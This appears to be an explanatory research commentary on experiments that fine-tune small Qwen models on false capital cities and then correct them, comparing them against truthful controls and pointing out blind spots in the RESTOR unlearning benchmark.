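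Each model trained on false capitals had a matched control that received the same training with the true capitals instead. Comparing the two separates the effect of the falsehoods from the effect of further training.

The main correction experiment gave Qwen2.5-1.5B documents that replaced the true capitals of 11 countries with false ones. Both this model and its control were then trained either on the true statements or, for the same number of updates, on background text that left those countries out. The experiment was run three times, with different countries and random seeds.

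After training on the true statements, the models previously trained on false ones preferred the correct capital in 96.4% to 100% of direct comparisons. Their accuracy in the game was 10.8%, slightly below the 12.5% expected by chance, while the controls, corrected in the same way, scored 88.4%. To isolate the effect of the false training, Tian and Rizoiu calculated the change in score from after background training to after correction, then subtracted the controls' change. The results were −67.3, −27.3 and −72.4 points.

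They conclude that correction restores the fact but not the decisions built on it. But they report in their appendix that the falsely trained models scored between 81.1% and 93.5% in the game before correction, even though they had learned the false capitals. The false training had therefore left most decisions intact, and the later training on true statements destroyed them.

The models picked the false capital on only 25 of 825 boards, so lingering belief in the false capitals does not explain the collapse either. They answered "true" to 50.1% of the questions where that was correct and to 49.0% of the others, so their answers barely depended on which answer was correct. The sequence of false and then true training had somehow damaged their ability to answer this kind of question.

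The finding comes from one small model and one kind of fact. Tian and Rizoiu screened nine combinations of model and fact, and six failed before the false training began because the models could not play the game well enough. Of the remaining three, only the one behind this finding had controls that stayed competent throughout. When false statements appeared alongside true ones instead of replacing them, correction brought direct preference to 98.8% and lowered game accuracy only from 88.8% to 82.7%, with no consistent difference from the controls.

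Direct questions like RESTOR's can miss this kind of damage, which can also affect facts that never appear to be lost. In another experiment, with half as many false statements, Tian and Rizoiu found that an even smaller Qwen model still preferred the true capital in 15 of 33 cases. In those cases, however, the true answer's advantage had shrunk from 18.4 to 0.15 in log-probability per token, and some choices in the game moved to the false capital. RESTOR would count such answers as unaffected. A harder version of the benchmark could ask the clean and unlearned models questions that depend on a restored fact, such as whether two people were born in the same country.

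The truthful control would also help explain why RESTOR's corruption lowers accuracy. When Rezaei and colleagues used documents with false facts about only 25 of their 50 people, accuracy fell by 17.7 points for those people and 14.7 points for the other 25. Some of this loss could come from training on thousands of short, similar documents, whether or not the facts in them are true.

Tian and Rizoiu found losses of that kind on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Training a larger Qwen model to name Beijing as the capital of Spain lowered its score by 4.39 points, but training it on matched documents that named Madrid lowered it by 4.07. In one of two repeat runs, the truthful documents did far more harm than the false ones. Unlearning should reverse both kinds of damage, because the clean model has neither. But a method that makes false statements less likely has no obvious way to repair general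 forgetting. Training the clean model on truthful versions of the RESTOR documents would show how much of the twenty-point drop comes from general forgetting.
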